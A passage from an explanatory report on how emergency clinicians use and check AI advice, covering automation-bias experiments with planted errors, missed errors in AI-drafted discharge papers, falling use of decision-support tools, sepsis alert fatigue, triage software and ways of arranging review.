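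The re-analysis focuses on anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to information one has already seen. The experts' final estimates followed their own earlier judgements slightly more closely than they followed the AI. Experts crossed the 25% line to the AI's side in only 67 of the 560 estimates, and they were reluctant to do so whether the AI's estimate was right or wrong. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that uncritical acceptance of the AI's estimates was probably not the main bias.

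Giving an adviser's estimate a weight of about one half is sensible if the adviser is independent of you and about as good as you are. But experts still moved their estimates towards the AI's when it was poor, although less than when it was good.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The weight they gave its advice fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four experience bands, from under five years to over fifteen. Experts who had been confident when working alone relied on the AI a little less, but those who felt confident while using it had relied on it more. A doctor may feel sure of an AI-assisted decision partly because its advice matched her own view.

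Agreement between clinician and AI is a particular problem when both are wrong. In a third paper on the experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) found that experts followed the AI more closely when its estimate matched their own mistaken one. Time pressure weakened this link, contrary to the team's expectations. The paper also cites a study by Rosenbacke of doctors using AI to assess the risk of repeated ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study. For the 79-year-old, a doctor who had already taken the daughter's remark to mean "no blood thinners" would find the same conclusion in the summary and have less reason to ask about it.

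### Decisions about injured children

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested clinicians in conditions closer to an emergency. The 35 participants were surgeons, emergency physicians, critical care physicians and other clinicians from six American health systems, all trained in trauma care. Each watched 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. A recorded voice gave the ambulance report and then the examination findings, which took about a minute and a half. The clinicians then had a 30-second countdown to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery.

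Three cases had no AI. In three others, a display collected the vital signs and findings as the voice reported them. In the remaining six, the same display also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation for each decision after the voice finished. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made 3 of every 12 wrong, choosing borderline cases so that the mistakes would look realistic. They told participants that the system could make mistakes but did not say how often.

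Without AI, clinicians were right about 56% of the time. With recommendations, they were right in 64% of the answers they settled on while the voice was still speaking and in 68% of later ones. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). The information display alone made no detectable difference. Accuracy was low overall because the researchers deliberately picked difficult cases.

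The recommendations may not explain all of the improvement in accuracy. Answers that clinicians gave before any recommendation appeared were already correct 64% of the time, compared with 55% for early answers in the information-only cases, although the display was the same until then. This gap arises partly because the 64% excludes clinicians who later corrected an early mistake, and chance may explain some of the rest.

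The AI's recommendation was wrong for 102 decisions. In 31 of these, the clinician had answered and moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. In one, the clinician ran out of time before answering. The table shows the other 70.

| Clinician's answer when the wrong recommendation appeared | Decisions | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Already right | 31 | 2 |
| Already wrong | 27 | 26 |
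| None yet | 12 | 6 |

The first row is the most encouraging result in this field for people who trust clinicians to reject bad advice. It covers only 31 decisions, though, so the true rate of switching could be anywhere from about 2% to 21%. In the second row, the AI confirmed an existing mistake and almost nobody reconsidered. But clinicians also kept most of their wrong answers when the AI was right, so much of this was probably commitment to an early decision. In the last row, half the answers were wrong, which is close to the same clinicians' error rate without AI, so it does not show that the advice misled anyone.

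For about half of the decisions, clinicians gave a first answer after hearing only the ambulance report and the first vital signs. They changed an answer in just 11% of all decisions. An emergency physician valued a conflicting recommendation because it "forces me to stop and think", while a surgeon found the disagreement "discomfiting". Twelve of the 35 participants ignored the recommendations.

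Mastrianni and colleagues discuss two earlier experiments whose participants were not experts. In the first, people saw an AI prediction before they began, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the second, people made their own decision before they saw the advice, and those with more time were readier to accept it. Hurry may therefore make people stick with whatever came first, whether the AI's advice or their own decision. This would protect a trauma doctor who has already decided correctly, but work against a doctor who opens an AI summary before meeting the patient.

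### Physicians given deliberately wrong advice

A language model can give plausible reasons for its diagnosis, unlike a tool that only displays a number next to an image. Qazi and colleagues tested how physicians use a language model's advice in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

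Physicians offered unaltered AI advice gave the correct top diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those offered flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points. Overall diagnostic reasoning scores were 14 points lower in the flawed-advice group. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors in the advice. If the errors affected diagnoses only in those three cases, the adjusted gap in top diagnoses for them would have been about 37 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

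That is a big effect in physicians who had AI training and an average of 12.5 minutes per case. The trial compared good advice with a mixture of good and bad advice. It had no comparison group without access to AI, so it does not show that flawed advice is worse than none. It also provides no evidence about hurry, except that having plenty of time did not protect these physicians from flawed advice.

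A successor trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases again contained errors. Physicians who also saw cues warning them about the model's likely accuracy scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The physicians without warnings evidently missed problems they could have noticed.

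*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
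|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps include both the harm from wrong suggestions and the benefit from correct ones, so they overstate the harm. Still, the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

Other experiments had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites one in which 223 health professionals did much better with correct AI support, but did worse with incorrect support than with no AI. This finding is stronger than the Pakistani trial's, which had no comparison without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* covers another experiment, in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy from baseline to 61.7%. Showing them the model's explanations raised it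 only to 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement. An accompanying editorial predicted that the time pressures of ordinary practice would make such errors worse, but the experiment did not test this.

In a Korean trial, *Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System*, Ahn, Park and colleagues gave three written cases to 118 physicians who had recently worked in emergency departments. Some saw AI suggestions with supporting evidence, some saw suggestions without it, and some worked alone. Physicians who saw the suggestions agreed with the AI's diagnoses much more often than those who worked alone, but their own diagnoses were barely more appropriate, scoring 4.07 out of 5 compared with 3.99. Reviewers had judged the AI's suggestions clinically acceptable, so agreeing with them did no harm. The trial shows that emergency physicians move towards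 AI advice, but it did not test whether they would reject bad advice.

### Errors that clinicians notice and errors they miss

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial that tracked AI errors in real discharge papers at a children's emergency department. The researchers randomised 153 children who were going home and analysed 117 of them. For 59, staff assembled the discharge papers from standard templates. For the other 58, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a clinician then checked and signed.

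Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were reading them. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the child's record did not support (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded incorrectly (27%). The signed papers still contained 20 of these 44 errors, 16 of which were wrong expansions. The numbers are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

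None of the errors in the final records counted as seriously consequential, and families understood the AI-assisted papers about as well as the others. These results are reassuring about children well enough to go home. But with only 58 AI-assisted records, the trial could have missed a serious error that occurs in up to about 5% of cases. The analysis also excluded 36 of the 153 children, and Yesil's summary gives no reason.

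The difference probably arises because doctors can recognize an invented event from memory, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation looks plausible. If a draft says that a child vomited twice in the department, the doctor who looked after her remembers that she did not. A wrong expansion usually replaces a term that really is in the notes with a plausible medical phrase, and the words around it are correct. Because the draft no longer shows the abbreviation, the doctor has to suspect a phrase that looks fine and go back to the original note to catch the error.

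The same reasoning applies to other kinds of error. A drug dose ten times too high looks wrong to anyone who prescribes the drug, but a normal adult dose that is too high for a patient with failing kidneys looks fine until someone opens the blood results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, so the errors that are hardest to check would also be checked least. Omissions may be even worse, because the reader has no sentence to check.

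Clinicians cannot rely on their general impression of an answer either. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians rated answers to questions about their own patients. Their satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature cited. The study did not check whether the medical advice was correct, so it shows only that physicians can like a well-written answer even when its sources are unsound.

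Counting edits is a poor way to judge whether review works. A hospital that looked only at the 48 edited drafts would conclude that its doctors were careful and miss the 16 wrong expansions. Edits can also remove useful text. In a comparison of emergency discharge notes at a Korean hospital, reported by the urgent-care journal JUCM, physician-edited drafts scored slightly lower for completeness than unedited AI drafts (4.23 versus 4.34 out of 5). Physicians may have cut some of the text deliberately, and the edited notes still scored higher than notes they had written by hand.

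### Evidence that doctors do not simply copy

The largest trial with live patients had more favourable results. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes the specialist a report with a suggested diagnosis and tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China.

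Tao and colleagues checked whether specialists were copying the chatbot's assessments by comparing their notes for patients who had used it with their notes for patients who had not. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and it did little better than guessing. Separate comparisons of the history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment found no significant differences. They take this as strong evidence that doctors did not adopt the AI's text directly.

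The consultations were also hurried. Visits averaged 4.4 minutes without the chatbot and 3.1 minutes with it, and specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. The trial therefore shows that busy doctors can have AI advice in front of them without letting it dominate their notes.

The PreA study does not show that the specialists would catch a wrong report. The researchers planted no errors, and the chatbot's reports disagreed with the specialists' notes in only 2.8% to 5.7% of the cases they compared. In roughly a quarter to a third of cases, the specialist had left the relevant part of the notes blank, so any influence the report may have had can't be seen there. Comparing whole groups of notes also wouldn't reveal a doctor who accepted one bad suggestion in fifty. The specialists did use the suggestions in some sense, since 63 of the 72 who found PreA useful for decisions named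 its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

### Whether regular use weakens the ability to check

Experience reduced reliance on AI among the pathologists and reduced the harm from wrong suggestions among the radiologists. If clinicians learn to spot bad advice by making thousands of decisions themselves, trainees who make fewer unaided decisions might never get as good at it. Experienced clinicians could also lose some of the skill through lack of practice.

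That worry is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it in emergency medicine. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* traces the warnings largely to opinion pieces and surveys, which describe trainees accepting fluent answers too early. Comparing junior and senior doctors cannot settle the question, because most of today's senior doctors trained without AI. Researchers would need to follow clinicians over several years and test them regularly with the software switched off. Flawed advice lowered the Pakistani physicians' scores even after 20 hours of training, which suggests that a short course may not replace practice.

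Clinicians can also fail to use a skill they haven't lost. The physicians who did better after a warning cue still had the knowledge they needed but had trouble knowing when to apply it, and more unaided practice might not fix that.

### From experiments to the resuscitation room

None of these experiments took place during a real resuscitation, and the differences could make participants either more or less likely to catch wrong advice than they would be in one. The table compares how much of the advice was wrong and what participants could check it against.

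| Task | Wrong advice | What clinicians could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour-cell estimates | Substantial errors on about half the images | The image itself |
| Trauma cases | 25% of recommendations | A recorded report and vital signs |
| Mammograms | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | The image itself |
| Written diagnostic cases | 3 of 6 cases in one group | The case text and usual references |
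| Children's discharge papers | Real errors in 58 drafts | The record and their own memory of the child |

The image experiments transfer least well. A pathologist who doubts the AI can look at the cells again, because the image contains everything needed for the answer, but a clinician who doubts the words "Not anticoagulated" has nothing comparable to check. People are also bad at estimating percentages by eye, so relying on software is more reasonable for that task than for deciding whether a child needs surgery.

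Written and recorded cases, by contrast, leave out things a clinician can do at the bedside, such as examining the patient, questioning a relative or noticing a dialysis catheter. They also leave out colleagues, and in Adam Hart's account a physician who overheard the argument changed the treatment. Clinicians may catch more errors with a patient in front of them than on a screen, at least when the error concerns something they can see.

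Errors were also far more common in most of these experiments than a hospital would tolerate in software it had bought. People who see a wrong recommendation every few minutes have reason to stay alert, but they may stop looking closely when the software rarely errs, which is the vigilance decrement described earlier. The trauma clinicians also knew that they were in an experiment and that the system could be wrong.

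A countdown also reproduces real time pressure imperfectly. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, not from a time limit on each one. Clinicians in an emergency department also face interruptions, noise and fatigue, and often have to keep several patients in mind. The increase in reliance measured under a ten-second limit, from 0.48 to 0.54, could greatly underestimate the effect on a crowded night shift, or overestimate it for a trauma doctor who decides before looking at the screen.

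A hospital therefore cannot apply one value of *c* from this research everywhere. When a clinician has reached her own view first and the advice concerns something she can observe, it seems fair to expect her to reject most wrong advice. The trauma result of 2 in 31 and the removal of 18 of 22 unsupported statements both support this. When she depends on the software for the fact itself, it would be safer to assume that she will miss more than half of its errors. The closest evidence is that doctors missed 16 of 22 wrong expansions, even with the original notes available.

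The summary of the 79-year-old belongs in the second group. The night team would probably read it before examining her. It matched the letter, what the daughter said and the blood test, and the team could not open the system containing the record that contradicted it.

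## Whether busy clinicians use correct AI advice

If the software had advised the night team to find out what replaced the 79-year-old's warfarin, the advice would have helped her only if someone read it before choosing a treatment and nobody had already thought of the question. Clinicians respond to this kind of software at very different rates. Staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of their sepsis alerts in a year, while staff at five other hospitals evaluated 89% of theirs. In one emergency department, use of a language-model tool fell by more than half within a month.

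### Four weeks with SHAKED

Researchers tried SHAKED, a decision-support system that combines several large language models, for four weeks in a busy emergency department at a referral hospital. One of two parallel units had the software and the other worked as usual, and together they treated 1,138 patients. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, yet physicians' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the evaluation, which was published in *Nature Medicine*.

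Use also fell during each shift. According to Yesil, every additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a physician would open the software by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so this is not the same as a 28% fall in use. If a physician has a 68% chance of opening the software at the start of a shift, her odds are 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1. After *h* hours they are

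2.1 × 0.72ʰ

which gives her a 36% chance of opening it after four hours and a 13% chance after eight. The 68% starting point is an assumption, but the example shows how quickly an hourly fall of that size adds up.

Yesil attributes this to fatigue, although the data show only a link between use and hours worked. Late in a shift, a physician may also have fewer new patients and more she has already diagnosed. Use may have declined over the four weeks because the novelty faded, or because physicians learned when the software was worth opening. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which is some evidence that physicians were selective.

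Selective use matters because the patient loses nothing from unopened advice when the physician would have decided correctly anyway. With the invented error rates used earlier, the software prevents 55 errors per 1,000 decisions if clinicians open the advice every time and respond well to it. If they open it in a randomly chosen 68% of cases, it prevents about 37, and if they open it in 30%, about 17. They could open it far less often and keep most of the benefit if they opened it mainly for cases they would otherwise get wrong. But they would have to recognise those cases, and the 79-year-old's case probably looked settled once her daughter had spoken.

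Length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with SHAKED, but this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.077). Low use could have hidden a real benefit. If physicians used the software for only half of their patients and it saved 20 minutes each time, the unit's average would fall by ten minutes. Length of stay also depends on laboratory queues and free beds, which better advice does little to change.

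### What a small safety sample can rule out

One inappropriate output in a random sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate between almost zero and about 5.4% (one in 18). The sample is good evidence that most of SHAKED's outputs were appropriate, but it provides little evidence about rare, dangerous mistakes.

Yesil also reports that the researchers detected no adverse events. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the probability of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is a reasonable upper limit on the rate. For all 1,138 patients the limit would be about 0.26%, but patients whose doctors never opened SHAKED provide no evidence about its safety. If half the patients were in the unit with the software and physicians used it for half of those, about 285 patients remain and the limit rises to 1.1%. At that rate, a department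 that used the software for 200 patients a day could harm about two of them daily.

### Physicians who doubt that they need it

Clinicians sometimes keep using AI tools. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a 30-day hospital pilot in which 18 of 28 senior physicians used a language model daily and five stopped after first trying it. They put up with technical faults in the first week, including a launch icon that was missing for some patients. The active users averaged only 2.32 conversations a day, so they probably consulted it about few of their patients. They came from nine specialties, most of which give doctors more time to type a question than emergency medicine does.

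In *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*, a researcher simulated an automated system by giving physicians diagnostic suggestions while they assessed patients at triage. In interviews afterwards, the physicians were reluctant to count themselves among the clinicians who would benefit. They also wanted the suggestions kept out of the patient's record, which would make it hard to find out later whether a doctor had ignored a correct one.

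### Seven alerts for one case of sepsis

Clinicians can leave SHAKED closed, but an alert interrupts them whether or not they want advice. In *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department* (Glauser, 2025), Kerstin de Wit, an emergency medicine professor who developed a tool to flag possible clots in the lung, said that electronic records have a history of "implementing warnings that you ignore". Alister Martin, an emergency physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, compared closing the existing pop-ups to "a sword fight".

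Sepsis is rare enough that most alerts can be false, as they were at Michigan. Take 1,000 patients, 3% of whom have sepsis, and an alert with 80% sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it flags) and 85% specificity (the share of patients without sepsis it correctly leaves unflagged). It flags 24 of the 30 patients with sepsis and about 146 of the 970 without it. Staff therefore have to assess about seven patients for each true case. For a condition with prevalence *p*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *q*,

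alerts per true case = 1 + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) / (*s*·*p*)

The table changes one number at a time.

| Per 1,000 patients | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% have sepsis, 80% sensitivity, 85% specificity | 24 | 146 | 7.1 |
| Sensitivity rises to 95% | 29 | 146 | 6.1 |
| Specificity rises to 95% | 24 | 49 | 3.0 |
| 10% of patients have sepsis | 80 | 135 | 2.7 |
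| 1% of patients have sepsis | 8 | 149 | 19.6 |

Avoiding false alarms cuts the workload by more than half, whereas catching more cases barely reduces it. The same software would also seem much better in a resuscitation area, where many patients are very ill, than in a waiting room, where few are.

Martin told Glauser that when an ambulance crew brings in a patient, he has about three minutes to catch up on the chart before he must start making decisions. If each alert took three minutes to assess, staff would spend eight and a half hours on all 170 alerts, or 21 minutes for each of the 24 correctly flagged patients. Doctors would already suspect sepsis in some of those patients. If they suspected it in 18, staff would spend nearly an hour and a half assessing alerts for each of the six new cases.

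That might still be a good use of staff time if those six patients would otherwise have gone untreated for hours. But the next alert interrupts a nurse and is probably false, so it makes sense for her to finish what she is doing first. Alert fatigue can develop this way even when each decision to wait is reasonable.

### How often staff respond

An override rate is the share of alerts or recommendations that clinicians dismiss or act against. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. It attributes the low rate to alert fatigue and workload as well as the model's failings.

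A low response rate does not show how much correct advice staff missed. In the example above, staff acknowledged 13% of 170 alerts, or 22. If they picked those 22 at random, about three would be for patients with sepsis, and staff would miss 21 of the 24 correct alerts. If they could recognise false alarms at a glance, all 22 could be true cases, and they would miss only two. To tell which happened, a hospital has to find out what happened to the patients whose alerts staff ignored.

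*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviews several tools, one of which helped clinicians state why they wanted a scan so that other software could score whether it was appropriate. A low score triggered an alert, which took clinicians an average of 24 seconds to deal with. They changed the scan in response to an alert in only 0.1% of all imaging orders. The alerts therefore had almost no effect on which scans patients received, but the 0.1% figure is not the share of alerts that clinicians accepted, because many orders never triggered one.

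Staff responded much more often to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts across 469,419 hospital encounters at five hospitals, and staff entered an evaluation for 89% of them. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. One hospital's previous alerts used rules similar to ones that had been right for fewer than 20% of patients elsewhere.

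Staff had evaluated only 53% of the alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours, leaving about 8,500 unevaluated at that point. Doctors may have treated some of those patients without filling in the page. At one hospital, clinicians' feedback also led the developers to delay the alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This should reduce false alarms, but correct alerts will also reach staff later.

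The 2026 commentary credits much of TREWS's success to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it. That is plausible, but the commentary notes that the two systems also differed in training data, prediction target and institutional support. The 13% and 89% figures are only roughly comparable, because acknowledging an alert and entering an evaluation are different actions.

### Whether prompt responses save lives

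The most encouraging result for TREWS comes from Adams and colleagues' study of more than 590,000 patient encounters, as described in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when the alert went unaddressed.

Nobody randomly assigned patients to a fast or slow response, so the two groups may have differed from the start. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with sepsis, half have typical signs such as fever, and 10% of them die. The other half have vague symptoms, and 18% of them die. Suppose the alert has no effect on survival, but clinicians find typical cases easier to confirm.

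| | Typical signs | Vague symptoms | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 400 | 200 | 76 of 600 (12.7%) |
| Not confirmed within three hours | 100 | 300 | 64 of 400 (16.0%) |

Mortality is 3.3 points lower in the promptly confirmed group, although the alert prevented no deaths. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as temperature and blood pressure, but it is harder to adjust for how ill a patient looked or how short-staffed the ward was that night. A simple comparison could also hide some of the benefit if clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients, who are the most likely to die.

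Random assignment avoids most of this problem. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts in emergency care, but only three measured what happened after hospitals started using the alerts. One of the three, a single-centre trial in Thailand, randomly assigned clusters of patients to a machine-learning alert or standard care. Among patients with sepsis, 68% in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the standard-care group. This 8.3-point difference amounts to one more patient treated within the hour for every 12 with sepsis. By three hours, the difference had narrowed to about 5.5 points.

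This trial is better evidence that an alert can change what busy clinicians do, because the alert was assigned at random. The effect was modest, partly because most patients in the standard group also got antibiotics within the hour. The percentages cover only patients with sepsis, so they don't count others who received antibiotics they did not need.

The other two studies were the TREWS research and a before-and-after study of a deep-learning alert, probably COMPOSER. Two of the three studies reported significant benefits for patients as well as faster treatment. A before-and-after study can count every patient with sepsis, including those whose alerts staff ignored, so it avoids comparing staff who responded promptly with those who responded slowly. However, anything else the hospital changed in the same period, such as staffing or a campaign about sepsis, could also have contributed to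 any improvement.

For warning systems more generally, *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems* counted 70 reported outcomes, of which 14 were earlier warnings, 7 were more timely reactions, and 6 were reduced mortality. Evidence of an earlier warning was therefore more common than evidence that anyone reacted sooner. These counts are not success rates, because a study that did not measure deaths could not report a reduction in them.

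### Triage advice in three emergency departments

Triage software can give its advice when a nurse already has to make the decision. Taylor and colleagues studied such a tool in three emergency departments of one American health system, and *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to estimate the tool's financial effects. The tool uses a patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems to predict three risks: death or intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission. Within seconds it recommends one of five urgency levels and explains why in plain language. The nurse can choose a different level.

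The table compares the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days after. The first row is the total minus the other two rows.

| Triage level | Before (83,404 visits) | After (91,244 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2, most urgent | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3, intermediate | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4–5, least urgent | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |

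Nurses probably followed many of the recommendations, since they put far more patients in the least urgent levels, where departments often treat people in a separate fast track. Agreement with the tool would not by itself show that it had influenced them.

The number of patients in the two most urgent levels hardly changed. Researchers can't tell from these totals whether nurses became better at recognising critical illness, because the totals would be the same if the tool had moved some critically ill patients down a level and replaced them with less ill patients. To find out, they have to compare each patient's level with what happened to that patient afterwards.

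Median length of stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of the 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences. Length of stay includes treatment as well as waiting, so patients did not necessarily see a doctor 19 minutes sooner. The departments also handled 7,795 more visits without additional space or staff, so much of the time saved went into treating more people, and a clinician on a busy shift may not have had more time for each patient.

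Some of these changes could have happened without the software. If the extra patients mostly had minor problems, they would have raised the share of patients in the least urgent levels, 4 and 5, and shortened the median stay. But even if all 7,840 extra visits in the table had been minor, that share would have reached only 30.4%, not the actual 35.4%. Extra minor cases also cannot explain why level 3 had 4,478 fewer patients.

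Other explanations are harder to check. The departments introduced the tool between May 2021 and April 2023, during the pandemic. The study compared the 180 days before each site's start date with the 180 days after, which are opposite halves of the year, though the staggered start dates may have evened out some of the seasonal differences. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences may remain. Danaher, whose subsidiary Radiometer sells the tool, funded their analysis, and two of the authors are entitled to royalties.

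Nurses who overrule a model may be right about an individual patient but still be less accurate overall. In a study summarised by the medical information service epocrates, nurses and a model each predicted at triage whether patients would be admitted, over 46,912 visits. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. Because each prediction was yes or no, the entire difference comes from the patients on whom they disagreed, and the model was right about more of them. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's brought no improvement.

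A hospital would therefore do well to use the model's forecast for planning beds, even when a nurse disagrees. The result does not carry over easily to treatment, because a wrong admission forecast might leave a bed empty, whereas a wrong triage level could keep a patient with bleeding inside the skull in the waiting room.

### What happened in other emergency departments

Saleem and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, published between January 2015 and February 2025, of AI decision support in emergency departments. Of the 20 with usable information on evaluation, eight tested a system live or prospectively, seven relied only on past records, and the rest mainly studied clinicians' opinions, simulated cases or tools already in use. Of the 18 with enough detail about implementation, only three described a system in full routine operation.

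None of the 23 studies tested a generative language model, so the review cannot show whether the decline in SHAKED's use is typical. The reviewers also did not grade the quality of the studies, so a weak before-and-after comparison counts as much as a careful one.

The review concludes that adoption depended more consistently on connection to the electronic record, fit with clinicians' work and clinicians' involvement than on the algorithm's accuracy alone. This agrees with the high response to TREWS, but the evidence for it is weak because the review describes two of the tools inconsistently. It cites one triage model both as a successful integration with existing systems and as an example of the problems caused by a lack of integration. It also describes a tool for recording patients' main complaints as embedded in the electronic record in one passage and as not embedded in another.

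Clinicians might use software for the simpler reason that it saves them work. That second tool cut the typing needed to enter a patient's main complaint from 11.6 keystrokes to 0.6, and the share of complaints recorded in a standard form rose from 26.2% to 97.2%. A nurse benefits every time she uses it, whereas a sepsis alert gives her extra work and benefits perhaps one patient in seven.

Alerts can still prompt fast action when staff have a clear next step. One system in the review, developed by Liu and colleagues, reads heart tracings and sends an alert to doctors' phones when it detects a heart attack. After the hospital introduced it, the time from arrival to reopening the blocked artery fell from 69 to 61 minutes. A combined measure of deaths, further heart attacks and hospital stays for heart failure over the following year did not improve significantly. The eight-minute gain may be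 too small to affect that measure, or the study may have included too few patients to detect an effect.

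## How review and escalation can be arranged

A hospital can choose when a clinician sees AI advice, what appears next to it and who else must review the case. The table lists seven ways to do this, and hospitals can combine them.

| Arrangement | What prompts a second look | Whose time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician answers first | Her answer differs from the AI's | The treating clinician's |
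| Sources and gaps on display | A date, conflict or blank on the screen | The treating clinician's |
| AI silent unless an error seems likely | A warning | The treating clinician's |
| AI abstains | Low confidence or a missing input | Whoever takes the referred case |
| AI takes the history | Every case needs approval | The approving physician's |
| Fixed escalation rule | A listed combination of facts | A senior's, pharmacist's or second reader's |
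| Call by patient or family | Their own worry | A separate team's |

### Recording a judgement first

In the first arrangement, the doctor enters her own answer before the software shows its recommendation. The best reason for doing this is that trauma clinicians who had already reached the right answer rarely gave it up for wrong advice. But clinicians who had reached a wrong answer were just as reluctant to give it up. Asking doctors to record their answers first could therefore entrench bad judgements as well as protect good ones.

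Typing an answer takes perhaps 20 seconds. The German intensive-care physicians who made 39 decisions an hour would spend 13 minutes of each hour typing if they did this for every decision, but only 80 seconds if they did it for the four larger ones. The hospital could also use the entries to measure how often its clinicians abandon a right answer for wrong advice, which it cannot work out from final decisions alone.

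This arrangement suits recommendations better than summaries, because a doctor often needs to read the summary before she can judge anything. The software could still ask her one question first, such as "Is this patient on an anticoagulant, and how do you know?" If she types "unknown" and the summary then says "Not anticoagulated", she has some reason to be suspicious. But a doctor in a hurry may type any answer to get past the question.

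### Sources, dates and gaps beside the advice

A display can put the age of the letter, the daughter's exact words and the failed request for pharmacy records next to the advice. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends that software show clinicians which inputs are missing. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with ten outpatient physicians about how they would review an AI's conversations with patients. The physicians wanted to be able to read the original conversation as well as the summary.

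Clinicians may not read the source even when it is available. Doctors at the children's emergency department had the original notes and still missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. The content of the display also seems to matter. In the experiments described earlier, warning cues helped physicians, but a model's explanations barely did. The tasks were different, but a warning about a weak point would plausibly help more than an argument for the answer.

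A clinician can read "Pharmacy record: not retrieved" in a couple of seconds, but acting on it requires a phone call, and there may be nobody to call at two in the morning.

Almost every emergency patient's record is missing something, so a display that listed every gap would soon cause alert fatigue. A better rule is to show a gap only if filling it could change the advice. If the old letter mentions diabetes, the other items missing from the 79-year-old's stroke score can be left off the screen because they could not change the advice. The display must still show that the pharmacy record is missing, because that record could.

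The software can only report gaps it can detect. If nobody ever connected the hospital to the pharmacy's system, no request fails and no warning appears. The hospital can avoid this by listing the sources it expects for each kind of decision and showing the status of each one, including those it cannot reach.

### Silence unless an error seems likely

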